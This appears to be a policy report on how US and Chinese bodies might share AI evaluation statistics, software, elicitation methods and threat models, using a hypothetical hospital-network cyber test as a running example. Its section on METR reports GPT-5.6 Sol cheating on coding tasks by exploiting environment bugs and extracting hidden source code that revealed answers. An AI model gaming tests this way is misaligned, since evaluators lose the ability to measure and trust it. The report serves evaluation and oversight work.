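A model that passes 124 of 200 test items scores 62%, but another 200 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary between such sets of items. For items scored pass or fail, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. Here that is √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 3.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. Across many large tests, the true score will fall within margins calculated this way about 95% of the time.

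This calculation is right only if the items are independent. Suppose instead that they come in groups of five, with each group about a single computer network, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. (At 0 the items would be independent, and at 1 a model would pass or fail all five together.) The tester then has to multiply the margin by √(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3), or about 1.48, which widens it from 7 points to about 10. The 200 items give only as much precision as about 91 independent ones.

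The correction can be much bigger than this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated it for models from his employer, Anthropic. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. On a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. Any joint US–China test would also need to correct for questions repeated across languages. If testers ask a model 200 questions in both English and Chinese, and the results in the two languages have a correlation of 0.6, the 400 items give about as much information as 250 independent ones.

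The right margin also depends on what the reader wants to know. In the hospital evaluation, treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a margin of 5 points, and allowing for differences between the 40 tasks gave 11. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on the items in a test, and generalised accuracy, how well it would do on all similar items. If officials care only about those 40 simulated networks, the only uncertainty comes from the ten attempts at each, and the margin is a little under 4 points. If they care about hospital networks in general, which seems more likely, the margin is 11 points, so the 5-point figure is wrong in both cases.

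An American body reporting ±11 and a Chinese body reporting ±4 could both be right about the same data if they calculated uncertainty differently. A one-line note on the method would prevent confusion.

An average can also hide how consistent a model is. NIST found that a group of models scored about 83% on both a set of data table problems and a set of logic problems, but the models were more consistent when they repeated a table problem than when they repeated a logic problem. This could matter a great deal in security testing, where one model might always break into four networks out of five and never into the fifth, while another breaks into each of them 80% of the time. Both score 80%, but given three independent attempts, the second model would get into any particular network about 99% of the time.

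### When there are only ten attempts

The most realistic tests are expensive to run, so testers often have very few results. On one of UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, one model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to conclude that the second is twice as good.

The usual formula works badly here. It gives the first model a range of 2% to 58%, and if a model had failed all ten attempts it would give a margin of zero, as if ten failures proved that the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

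(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In effect, the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when there are fewer attempts. For 3 out of 10 it gives a range of 11% to 60%, and for 6 out of 10 it gives 31% to 83%.

These ranges overlap a lot, but ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so it is better to compare the models directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. This result doesn't establish a difference or rule one out. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the testers would need about 40 attempts with each model to have a good chance of confirming the gap.

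For dangerous abilities, the most useful statistic may be the 95% Wilson interval for 0 successes in 10 attempts, which runs from 0% to 28%. An official who hears that a rival's model "never succeeded" should therefore ask how many times the testers tried.

Statisticians disagree slightly about when to stop using the usual formula for confidence intervals. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on thousands of simulated tests with known true answers. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. They advise against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends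 Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results. Two governments could easily settle this by agreeing to use Wilson intervals throughout, since the two methods give nearly the same answer on large tests.

### How many items a comparison needs

Officials often want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. Before running a test, they can calculate whether it is big enough to tell them. Suppose they want to distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 65%, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% "power"). The number of items they need for each model is

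(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35)/0.05²

or about 1,500. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many items.

That figure is for two models taking separate tests. If both take the same test, the testers can compare them item by item, so neither model can score higher by getting easier items. Only the items on which the models disagree then affect the comparison. If they disagree on 20% of the items, a test of about 620 items is enough. Two governments that exchange only total scores lose this advantage, because the calculation requires either the models' scores on each item or a figure for how closely their results match.

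Repeating each question also helps. In a 198-question example from Miller, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition would help much less, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

Many published rankings would fail these checks. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test in twelve languages, has 322 items in its main set, and its top five specially trained systems disagree on only 3.6% of them. Under a stricter 1% limit on false alarms, it can reliably detect gaps between these systems of 3.6 points or more. The largest gap it found was 2.8 points, so it can't establish which of the five is best.

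In rankings of many models, some gaps will also look real by chance. A ranking of nine models involves 36 pairs, so a 5% false alarm rate for each pair would produce nearly two false alarms on average if all the models were equal. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours were no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that even with 12,032 questions, 2 of its 15 comparisons lost significance after correction.

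### One model, three results

No formula can decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

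The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the result under three rules.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
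|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR had no data on several of the longer tasks after excluding the cheating attempts. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

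Transformer points out that under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 20 times higher. The standard rule suits someone who wants to know whether the model can do the assigned work. Breaking into a test environment may also matter to someone worried about hacking, but it would be better to report the cheating separately than to count it as completed software.

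If an American and a Chinese body scored identical transcripts by different rules, each might suspect the other of lying. They could prevent this by exchanging their scoring rules in advance. A rule such as "we count cheating as failure" reveals almost nothing. Their methods for detecting cheating are much more sensitive, because a developer who knew them could train a model to cheat in ways they don't detect.

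### What a report should state

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, Canada's industry department), covers most of what a foreign reader would need. At minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and settings, the uncertainty and other limits, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% range of 74% to 89%, which is the same range the Wilson formula gives.

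ISED also recommends withholding dangerous datasets, methods of bypassing safeguards, and enough test items to prevent contamination. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. A rival government doesn't fit clearly into any of them. It is a government, but the guidance's examples of trustworthy recipients are members of an international network of testing bodies, and China is not a member.

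A report on the hospital evaluation could follow the Canadian list and still leave out the parts that would help an attacker.

| What to state | In the hospital evaluation | What to leave out for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the model lets non-experts attack a hospital | The stages at which amateurs usually fail |
| Method | 40 simulated networks, ten attempts at each | The networks and the instructions |
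| Model and settings | The version tested, with refusals removed | How the company removed them |
| Uncertainty and limits | 45%, ±11 points for similar networks | The score on each task |
| Conflicts of interest | The company supplied the model | Any confidential terms of the agreement |

The last row is easy to neglect. METR disclosed that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. A Chinese reader would want to know this, just as an American reader would want to know whether a ministry had reviewed a Chinese institute's report or could have blocked its conclusions.

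The American guidance is public too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), came out in February as a finished report. It is the source of the distinction between benchmark and generalised accuracy. It also recommends generalised linear mixed models, a statistical technique that estimates the difficulty of each question along with each model's ability. On data from 22 models, the technique often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions.

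In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Canadian guidance mentions, built on the NIST draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, which includes the US and Britain, tells evaluators to report uncertainty, run each item several times, keep full logs and calculate how many items they need. It also advises them to improve their prompts on separate items from those used for the final score, because otherwise the prompts may suit those particular items and make the score too high.

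The hospital testers broke this last rule by refining their instructions on the same 40 tasks that they reported. The network suggests reserving 20–30% of items for the final score, which would have left them with about 10 tasks and a margin of about 22 points instead of 11. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, but no split works well with so few tasks. The testers could either build more tasks or state in the report that 45% may be slightly too high.

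Chinese rules use some of the same arithmetic. A 2024 technical document on security requirements for generative AI services, from the standards committee TC260, requires providers to draw at least 1,000 test questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. With 1,000 questions and a score of 90%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Because the 90% threshold applies to the sample, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would pass about one time in six, and a service at exactly 90% would fail almost half the time.

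An American statistician could ask whether the drafters intended this, and neither side would have to discuss which answers Beijing finds unacceptable. Another useful question is whether CAICT has written its own guidance on margins and repeated attempts. Cai Cuihong's objection to American-defined frameworks is weaker here than it was for risk categories, because no government controls statistical methods such as the Wilson interval.

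### Why this layer is low in sensitivity

Statistical and reporting methods are safe to share mainly because most of them are already public and available to Chinese testers. Miller published his formulas in 2024, and Chandrahas offers free software that performs many of the calculations. NIST continues to develop its guidance in the open, and in August it invited comments on another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

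The methods also work the same way for any subject. The margin of error for 200 questions about poetry is calculated the same way as for 200 questions about pathogens, so a tester can explain the calculation without mentioning pathogens. NIST already separates methods from test data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme that gives participating developers common metrics and scoring but keeps the test data from being used to train models.

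Finally, each government benefits when the other measures better. If a Chinese body reports that a model failed a test of bioweapons knowledge, Washington will want to know whether the model got 0 out of 10 questions right or 0 out of 1,000. The 95% Wilson upper limit on its success rate is 28% in the first case and 0.4% in the second. A government also benefits when others adopt conventions it already uses. NIST (2026) says that CAISI will advocate for American interests in the international network as well as for good measurement.

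This benefit is limited because a margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling. In the hospital evaluation, better elicitation raised the score by 30 points, nearly three times the 11-point margin. A body with perfect statistics but poor elicitation would have confidently reported a score of 15%.

### What it would still cost

Better measurement does help developers. Miller says his methods are for comparing models, training settings and prompts, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* notes that researchers use evaluations to guide their work. On this view, an American official who teaches a Chinese institute better testing methods may also be helping Chinese companies improve how they train models.

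A rough calculation shows how much statistical methods help a developer choose between two versions of a model. Suppose one version is truly 2 points better, and the two versions' results differ on 20% of the 1,000 items given to both. A developer who picks the higher score will choose the better version about 92% of the time. Calculating a margin of error wouldn't change that choice, because it doesn't change which score is higher. The statistics would show that the gap is uncertain and how many more items would help. With 2,000 items, the developer would choose correctly about 98% of the time.

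That is a real gain, especially for a company that makes hundreds of such choices, and it would avoid some work on changes that did nothing. But most of the gain comes from having another 1,000 good items, which a statistics note doesn't supply. Large developers can also hire people who know the formulas.

Researchers don't always use public methods. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 papers on AI tests ran any statistical tests. A recommendation from CAISI might therefore persuade Chinese developers to adopt a good habit they had neglected, but they could get the same recommendation from CAISI's published drafts, so refusing to repeat it in a meeting would protect very little.

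The second risk is that real sample sizes reveal what a tester is likely to miss, and can suggest what it cares about. Suppose a testing body says it uses 1,500 items for cyber attacks and 60 for chemistry. A reader can use the sample-size formula to work out that it can detect a 5-point change in cyber ability but only about a 25-point change in chemistry. A 15-point rise in chemistry would therefore probably go unnoticed, which is useful to anyone who wants to hide one. The reader might also conclude that chemistry matters less to that government, but that is much less certain, since chemistry experts may just be harder to hire.

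Sharing a test's margin of error and detection limit carries little risk when governments discuss the test publicly. CAISI has helped the American company Scale AI develop a chemistry test, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions and that the best models score about 67%. Anyone can calculate that score's margin of error, which is about 4 points if the questions are independent. The risk would be considerably higher for a test like the National Security Agency's classified cyber benchmark, because the detection limit would show how large an improvement the agency might miss.

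Even if a report leaves out the number of test items, a reader can often estimate it from the score and margin. For a score of 62% with a margin of 6.7 points, using the first formula in reverse gives about 200 items. Correlated items make the estimate less exact, but it will often be close enough. A body that wants to conceal the size of a test therefore has to report the margin less precisely as well, for instance by saying only that the score is "between 50% and 75%". For most tests, the resulting loss of information about the model would outweigh the benefit of concealing the test's size. The two governments could therefore freely exchange methods illustrated with invented numbers, and grade each real sample size together with its score.

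## Sharing evaluation software

Much of the software testers use to apply these statistical methods is also public, and anyone in Washington or Beijing can download several good evaluation frameworks for free. Officials therefore have little to decide about the code itself. The harder questions are what testers attach to it and whether they can trust the copy they install.

### How a framework is built

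*Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is probably the framework that government testers know best. UK AISI describes three main components. A data set is a table of tasks, each with its correct answer or marking guidance. A solver is the procedure for getting the model to attempt a task. It can be a single question or a long loop in which the model runs commands and reads the results. A scorer compares the outcome with the answer or guidance. Inspect also logs each run and manages sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can run code without reaching the tester's own machines.

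In one of the UK AI Security Institute's worked examples, a hacking test takes just over 20 lines of code. The data set contains the challenges. The solver prompts the model to find a hidden string, gives it two tools for running commands, and allows three attempts and 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the model's answer includes the right string. Everything runs inside Docker, a common program for isolating software.

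To turn this example into the hospital evaluation, testers would load a different data set and rewrite the instructions. They would still have to build the 40 simulated networks, but they could leave Inspect itself unchanged. A government can therefore publish software like Inspect and keep its tests private. A solver or scorer written for one test is more sensitive, because the solver may contain elicitation methods and the scorer may contain the answers. Inspect lets testers keep such code in separate packages, outside the public code.

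Developers can also use the same loop to train models, but Bucknall and colleagues think general research software may add very little, because so much of it already exists.

### Inspect, Moonshot, OpenCompass and FlagEval

Singapore and China have their own frameworks, and all of them are at least partly open.

| Framework | Maintainer | Licence | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AISI | MIT | Government testing bodies, researchers, developers |
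| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, set up by a Singapore government agency | Apache 2.0 | Singapore's AI safety institute; companies testing their own products |
| OpenCompass | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Apache 2.0 | Developers and researchers, mainly in China; public rankings |
| FlagEval | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Apache 2.0 for most of the released code | The academy's own testing service and rankings |

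The package listing for Inspect, *Framework for large language model evaluations*, confirms the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and pass on the code, and neither lets the maintainer exclude a foreign government. Western developers have also used the Chinese tools. The OpenCompass team says Meta has recommended OpenCompass to people working with Meta's Llama models.

The Beijing Academy is on the Entity List, so an American body would probably need a licence to send it a private improvement to FlagEval. The American body would probably not need one to post the same improvement on a public website.

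The four frameworks don't appear to share a format for logs or results. Two bodies can often run the same public test on the same open-weight model, but someone has to rewrite the task for the second framework and match up the scores. Bucknall and colleagues consider this a good reason to cooperate on evaluation software, because compatible tools would help countries interpret and build on each other's tests.

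### What happened when allies tested together

The best evidence on shared testing comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members used to call it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed the new name and a focus on measurement in San Diego in December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts ten member institutes, from the US, Britain, the EU, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, so China is not a member.

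The network has published three joint exercises. For the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with both Inspect and Moonshot. They reported that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in Moonshot, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and reviewed the answers. On average, one model answered acceptably 85% of the time and the other 74%. The testers used a third model as an automatic judge. It disagreed with the human reviewers on about 11% of the Mandarin answers and 19% of the Japanese ones, often because it passed answers that began with a warning but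 then gave the harmful information.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The network published the results at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of private information, again using Moonshot. This half tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%.

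Some of the differences between languages came from the test rather than the models. The models resisted some attacks better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian analysts concluded that this was because the models were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi and at using the translated tools. In most languages, the two automatic judges were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. An American body testing in English and a Chinese body testing in Mandarin could get different results from the same model partly because of their automatic judges.

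Britain led the other half, which covered hacking, and used Inspect. Testers from UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, called E and F in the report, on 119 tasks from two public sets, Intercode and Cybench. They ran each task ten times, then varied the settings one at a time.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Different instructions to the model | No significant effect on success |
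| Doubling the limit on how much text the model could process | Almost no extra successes |
| Removing the tool for running Python code | Slightly fewer successes, but 13 times as much text for Model E and 120 times for Model F on Intercode |
| Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about two-fifths between the lowest and highest settings; little change for Model F |
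| Switching from Intercode to Cybench | Model E's success rate fell from about 68% to 11% in one set of runs |

The two models probably reacted differently to temperature because their other settings differed. Model F's configuration excluded the least likely words at every step, which limited how random its output could become, while Model E's did not. Two bodies could therefore both report "temperature 1.0" while running quite different tests. The report names Model E as the sensitive one in its detailed analysis but Model F in its list of key findings. Anyone with the logs could check which is correct in a few minutes.

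Faults in the test environment may have affected the results more than any deliberate change except the choice of tasks. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a direct result. Another task required a download that the sandbox couldn't make, and both models failed it every time. Stronger models might have worked around these faults, but a score from this set-up probably understates what the models could do.

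The Cybench code came from CAISI, which had posted it online, although the US is not among the exercise's listed participants. A Chinese institute could have used it to run the same tests. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise, so the Chinese institute would have had more control than some of the network's own members. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models, written terms, and the right to keep using the tools they helped build. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept less, so a joint test between them would probably have to be two separate runs.

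### Tampered code

A framework is risky to share mainly because testers run it on valuable machines. It may hold the passwords for an unreleased model, and it relies on dozens of other packages that strangers maintain. In 2024, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool on many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust before adding the back door. Freund became suspicious largely because logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

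Someone who got malicious code into an evaluation framework could steal the passwords or quietly change the scores. If an altered scorer marked one success in ten as a failure, the hospital result would drop from 45% to 40.5%. That 4.5-point drop is well within the 11-point margin of error, so nobody would have much reason to investigate.

The usual first defence is to pin versions, which means installing one exact release, such as Inspect 0.3.132, rather than the newest. Testers also have to pin the packages that Inspect depends on. But pinning preserves old flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's changelog for Inspect includes a fix to the command for rescoring past results. Before the fix, the command would load a code file if a log listed that file as its scorer, so a tester on an older version who rescored a rival's log could have run the rival's code without meaning to.

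Independent review helps too, provided each government uses its own staff. But reviewers tend to read the parts that look like code, and the XZ attacker hid much of the back door in files that looked like test data. Running the framework offline prevents it from sending out stolen information, but testers usually need a connection to reach a closed model, and tasks that need a download will fail. Running offline also doesn't stop the framework from altering scores. To detect that, testers can run the scorer on some old transcripts whose correct scores they already know.

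### Logs and private add-ons

Logs are the easiest way to give away a private test by accident. A full log of the hospital evaluation would contain the 40 tasks, their answers and all 400 transcripts, including the successful attacks. A body that wants to show a rival how it ran the test should export only selected fields, such as the settings, an ID number for each task and, if it has agreed to share scores, the result of each attempt.

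Filters work well on numeric fields but badly on free text, because an error message might include the name of a simulated machine, or a scorer's explanation might quote the answer. A filter that passes only approved fields is safer than one that removes banned words. But the recipient can't check from a filtered log whether the scorer was right or whether the model cheated, so filtering makes the sharer's results somewhat less credible.

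Private add-ons can reveal a government's priorities even if nobody outside sees the code. Suppose an American tester asks on Inspect's public website for help connecting it to a simulator of water-plant controls. Anyone reading the request could guess what the next test is about. The tester could instead ask how to connect "an external simulator" and give the private package a generic name. This won't always work, because some bugs can't be explained without the details. And an agency that never discusses its add-ons in public has to repair them alone when an update to Inspect breaks them.

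### What a formal exchange would add

The code is freely available, so one government would achieve nothing by formally handing it to the other. The US government also doesn't own Inspect. Officials could gain more by comparing how their frameworks behave.

The American and Chinese bodies could each run a public test on the same open-weight model and try to explain any gap in their scores. Suppose both use the 79 Intercode tasks with ten attempts at each, and the American body gets 60% while the Chinese body gets 49%. They compare scores task by task and find that nine tasks need a download that the Chinese sandbox blocks. The model succeeded in 70% of the American attempts at those tasks and in none of the Chinese ones, which accounts for 8 of the 11 points. The other 3 could easily be chance. Each side now knows how far to trust the other's software, and neither has revealed a private test.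 The Americans might also learn something about automatic judging in Mandarin, which the network has had to study without a Chinese member.

The main drawback is that each side learns a little about the other's set-up. A rival who knew exactly which version of the software a testing body was about to use could look for flaws in it, so the two sides should disclose their versions after the run, once they have moved to new ones.

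An exchange could also give testers a contact for reporting security flaws. Chinese law lets testers report an undisclosed flaw abroad only to the product's maker, so the simplest arrangement would be for everyone to report flaws in Inspect to its maker, UK AISI, which would then warn all known users at the same time.

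## Sharing elicitation methods, threat models and test items

Definitions, statistics and software are mostly public, so a government loses very little by sharing them with a rival. Elicitation methods, threat models and test items contain far more private knowledge, and whether a score is meaningful depends largely on them. In the hospital evaluation, the model scored 15% on the testers' first try and 45% after further elicitation. If a Chinese body reported a score of 15% on a similar test, an American reader would want to know whether the testers had stopped at their first try.

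### How much elicitation changes a score

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model about as much as training it with five to twenty times the computing power. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes work by METR in which better elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than moving to another version of the model.

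The simplest method is to let the model work for longer. Testers normally cap the number of tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write, to save money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised these caps for six OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also let the models submit answers repeatedly and summarise their earlier work so they didn't run out of space.

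| Test | Usual cap, in tokens | Raised cap | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
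| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because their usual caps were already high. HealthBench had a very low cap and its scores still barely rose, so more compute doesn't always help. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

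Scoring rules matter too. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the model's answers was right. This suits an assessment of attackers who can keep trying, but it overstates how often a user who accepts the first answer would get a right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't.

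Cyber tests show some of the clearest gains from raising token caps. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI later estimated that the best models, when capped at 2.5 million tokens, succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. When capped at 50 million, they succeed as often on tasks that take about 14 hours.

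An attempt at the higher cap cost about $10 on average, so the 400 attempts in the hospital evaluation would cost about $4,000, far less than months of specialists' wages. A testing body that keeps its caps low may therefore miss much of what the model can do while saving only a small part of its budget.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that organises how it plans and uses tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general office and research tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, or by 14 if attempts interrupted by a software fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by 6 points. The scaffold that did worst with Opus also had different tools, so the way it organised the work may not explain the whole gap. Starace, an independent researcher, had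 predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support this.

The evidence is mixed on what an attacker could gain by adapting a model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised a fairly small open-weight Chinese model's success rate on student hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. They compared methods such as repeated attempts, revised instructions and further training to see how much each could improve the model within eight hours' use of one advanced chip.

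In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) modelled a much richer attacker. They trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. Its biology scores rose substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and learned to use web search better. Its hacking scores hardly moved. It had never refused those tasks, and it failed mainly through general weaknesses such as poor time management. Both sets of models are old by now, so the results are a better guide to why adapting a model helps than to how much it would help today.

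### A better test can make a better product

A method that improves a model's performance in a test will often improve it in ordinary use. A scaffold that helps a model keep track of a long simulated attack may also help a coding assistant keep track of a long bug fix. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so a technique that improves performance as much as a severalfold increase in computing power would be very valuable to them.

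*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), includes prompting and scaffolding among the know-how that AI companies may want to protect. It notes that some techniques can be described in a few sentences and can leak in casual conversation. Many also take few resources to apply, so a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download. The report takes no position on which techniques governments or companies should share.

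Officials should distinguish between gains that come from knowledge and gains that come from spending. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and any developer who reads their paper can raise a token cap. A Chinese company that doesn't do so probably lacks the computing power rather than the idea. We can't tell from public studies how much the unpublished techniques would add, which is a reason to be careful about sharing them but not to worry much about sharing the rest.

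### Four grades of elicitation

The Frontier Model Forum's experts disagreed on whether elicitation methods should be public, perhaps because the term covers very different methods. Sorting them into four grades makes the decision easier.

| Grade | In the hospital evaluation | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | State the token cap, the tools and the number of attempts | Public | Readers can interpret the score, and no model improves |
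| Generic published techniques | A command line, a file for notes, several attempts | Public | Developers already use them |
| Unpublished general techniques | A new way of keeping notes that also raises scores in coding and mathematics | Allies only, if the owner agrees | A rival could use it in all its products |
| Techniques specific to a hazardous field | Instructions that guide the model through the two hard stages | Nobody except the testers, the developer and the agencies responsible | They would help an attacker directly |

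The principles are useful because two governments could use them to agree on a short form to attach to every score. The form would state which version of the model they tested, whether it refused requests, what tools it had, how many tokens and attempts it got, and whether its score was still rising when they stopped. Even leading developers have not always reported such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave full details of elicitation for its chemical and biological tests.

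The form does reveal some of what testing will miss. A developer who knows that a testing body stops at 2.5 million tokens also knows that the body will miss abilities that appear only at 50 million. The best response is to raise the cap rather than hide it.

UK AISI has already published a checklist and a list of examples for generic techniques, such as having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. A private note listing which of these a testing body relies on most would be more sensitive, but perhaps only slightly, since UK AISI says that current methods often transfer poorly between models or tasks.

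Deciding whether to share an unpublished general technique takes the most judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest considering how easily a technique transfers to other models and tasks, and how long it will stay valuable before others discover or replace it. Suppose the hospital testers invent a way of keeping notes that raises scores by 8 points on their cyber test, 6 on a coding test and 5 on a mathematics test. They should keep it among allies, because a rival developer would want it. If a university publishes much the same idea six months later, the technique moves to the published grade and the reason for secrecy disappears. A testing body should therefore review its unpublished general techniques every few months.

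### What a threat model gives away

A threat model shows what a government fears, and a detailed one also shows what it knows. The fear behind the hospital evaluation is no secret, since criminals have been attacking hospitals for years. But marking the two hardest stages would show a rival where amateurs fail and how well American officials understand those failures. A threat model based on secret intelligence could even endanger an informant if it described something that only one group had tried. The steps in a threat model for a nuclear weapon would probably be Restricted Data.

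Two governments can often share a description of a likely attacker without revealing how the attack would work. If a foreign tester knows that the attacker is "four people with ordinary IT skills and a few thousand dollars", the tester can judge roughly how much elicitation to use. The model should have a modest budget and tools that anyone can buy, but not millions of dollars' worth of extra training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that elicitation should reflect the resources of the actors in its threat models, but marks the developer down slightly for not saying what those resources are.

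The description should also specify whether the attacker can try again. Wei and colleagues explain that someone working on a copy of a program can restart as often as they like, while a live system may lock them out after a few failures. A score based on ten attempts overstates the danger to a system that locks attackers out sooner. The attacker's profile doesn't reveal which stages are difficult, so a government could publish it, or give it to a rival under conditions, while sharing the stages only with allies.

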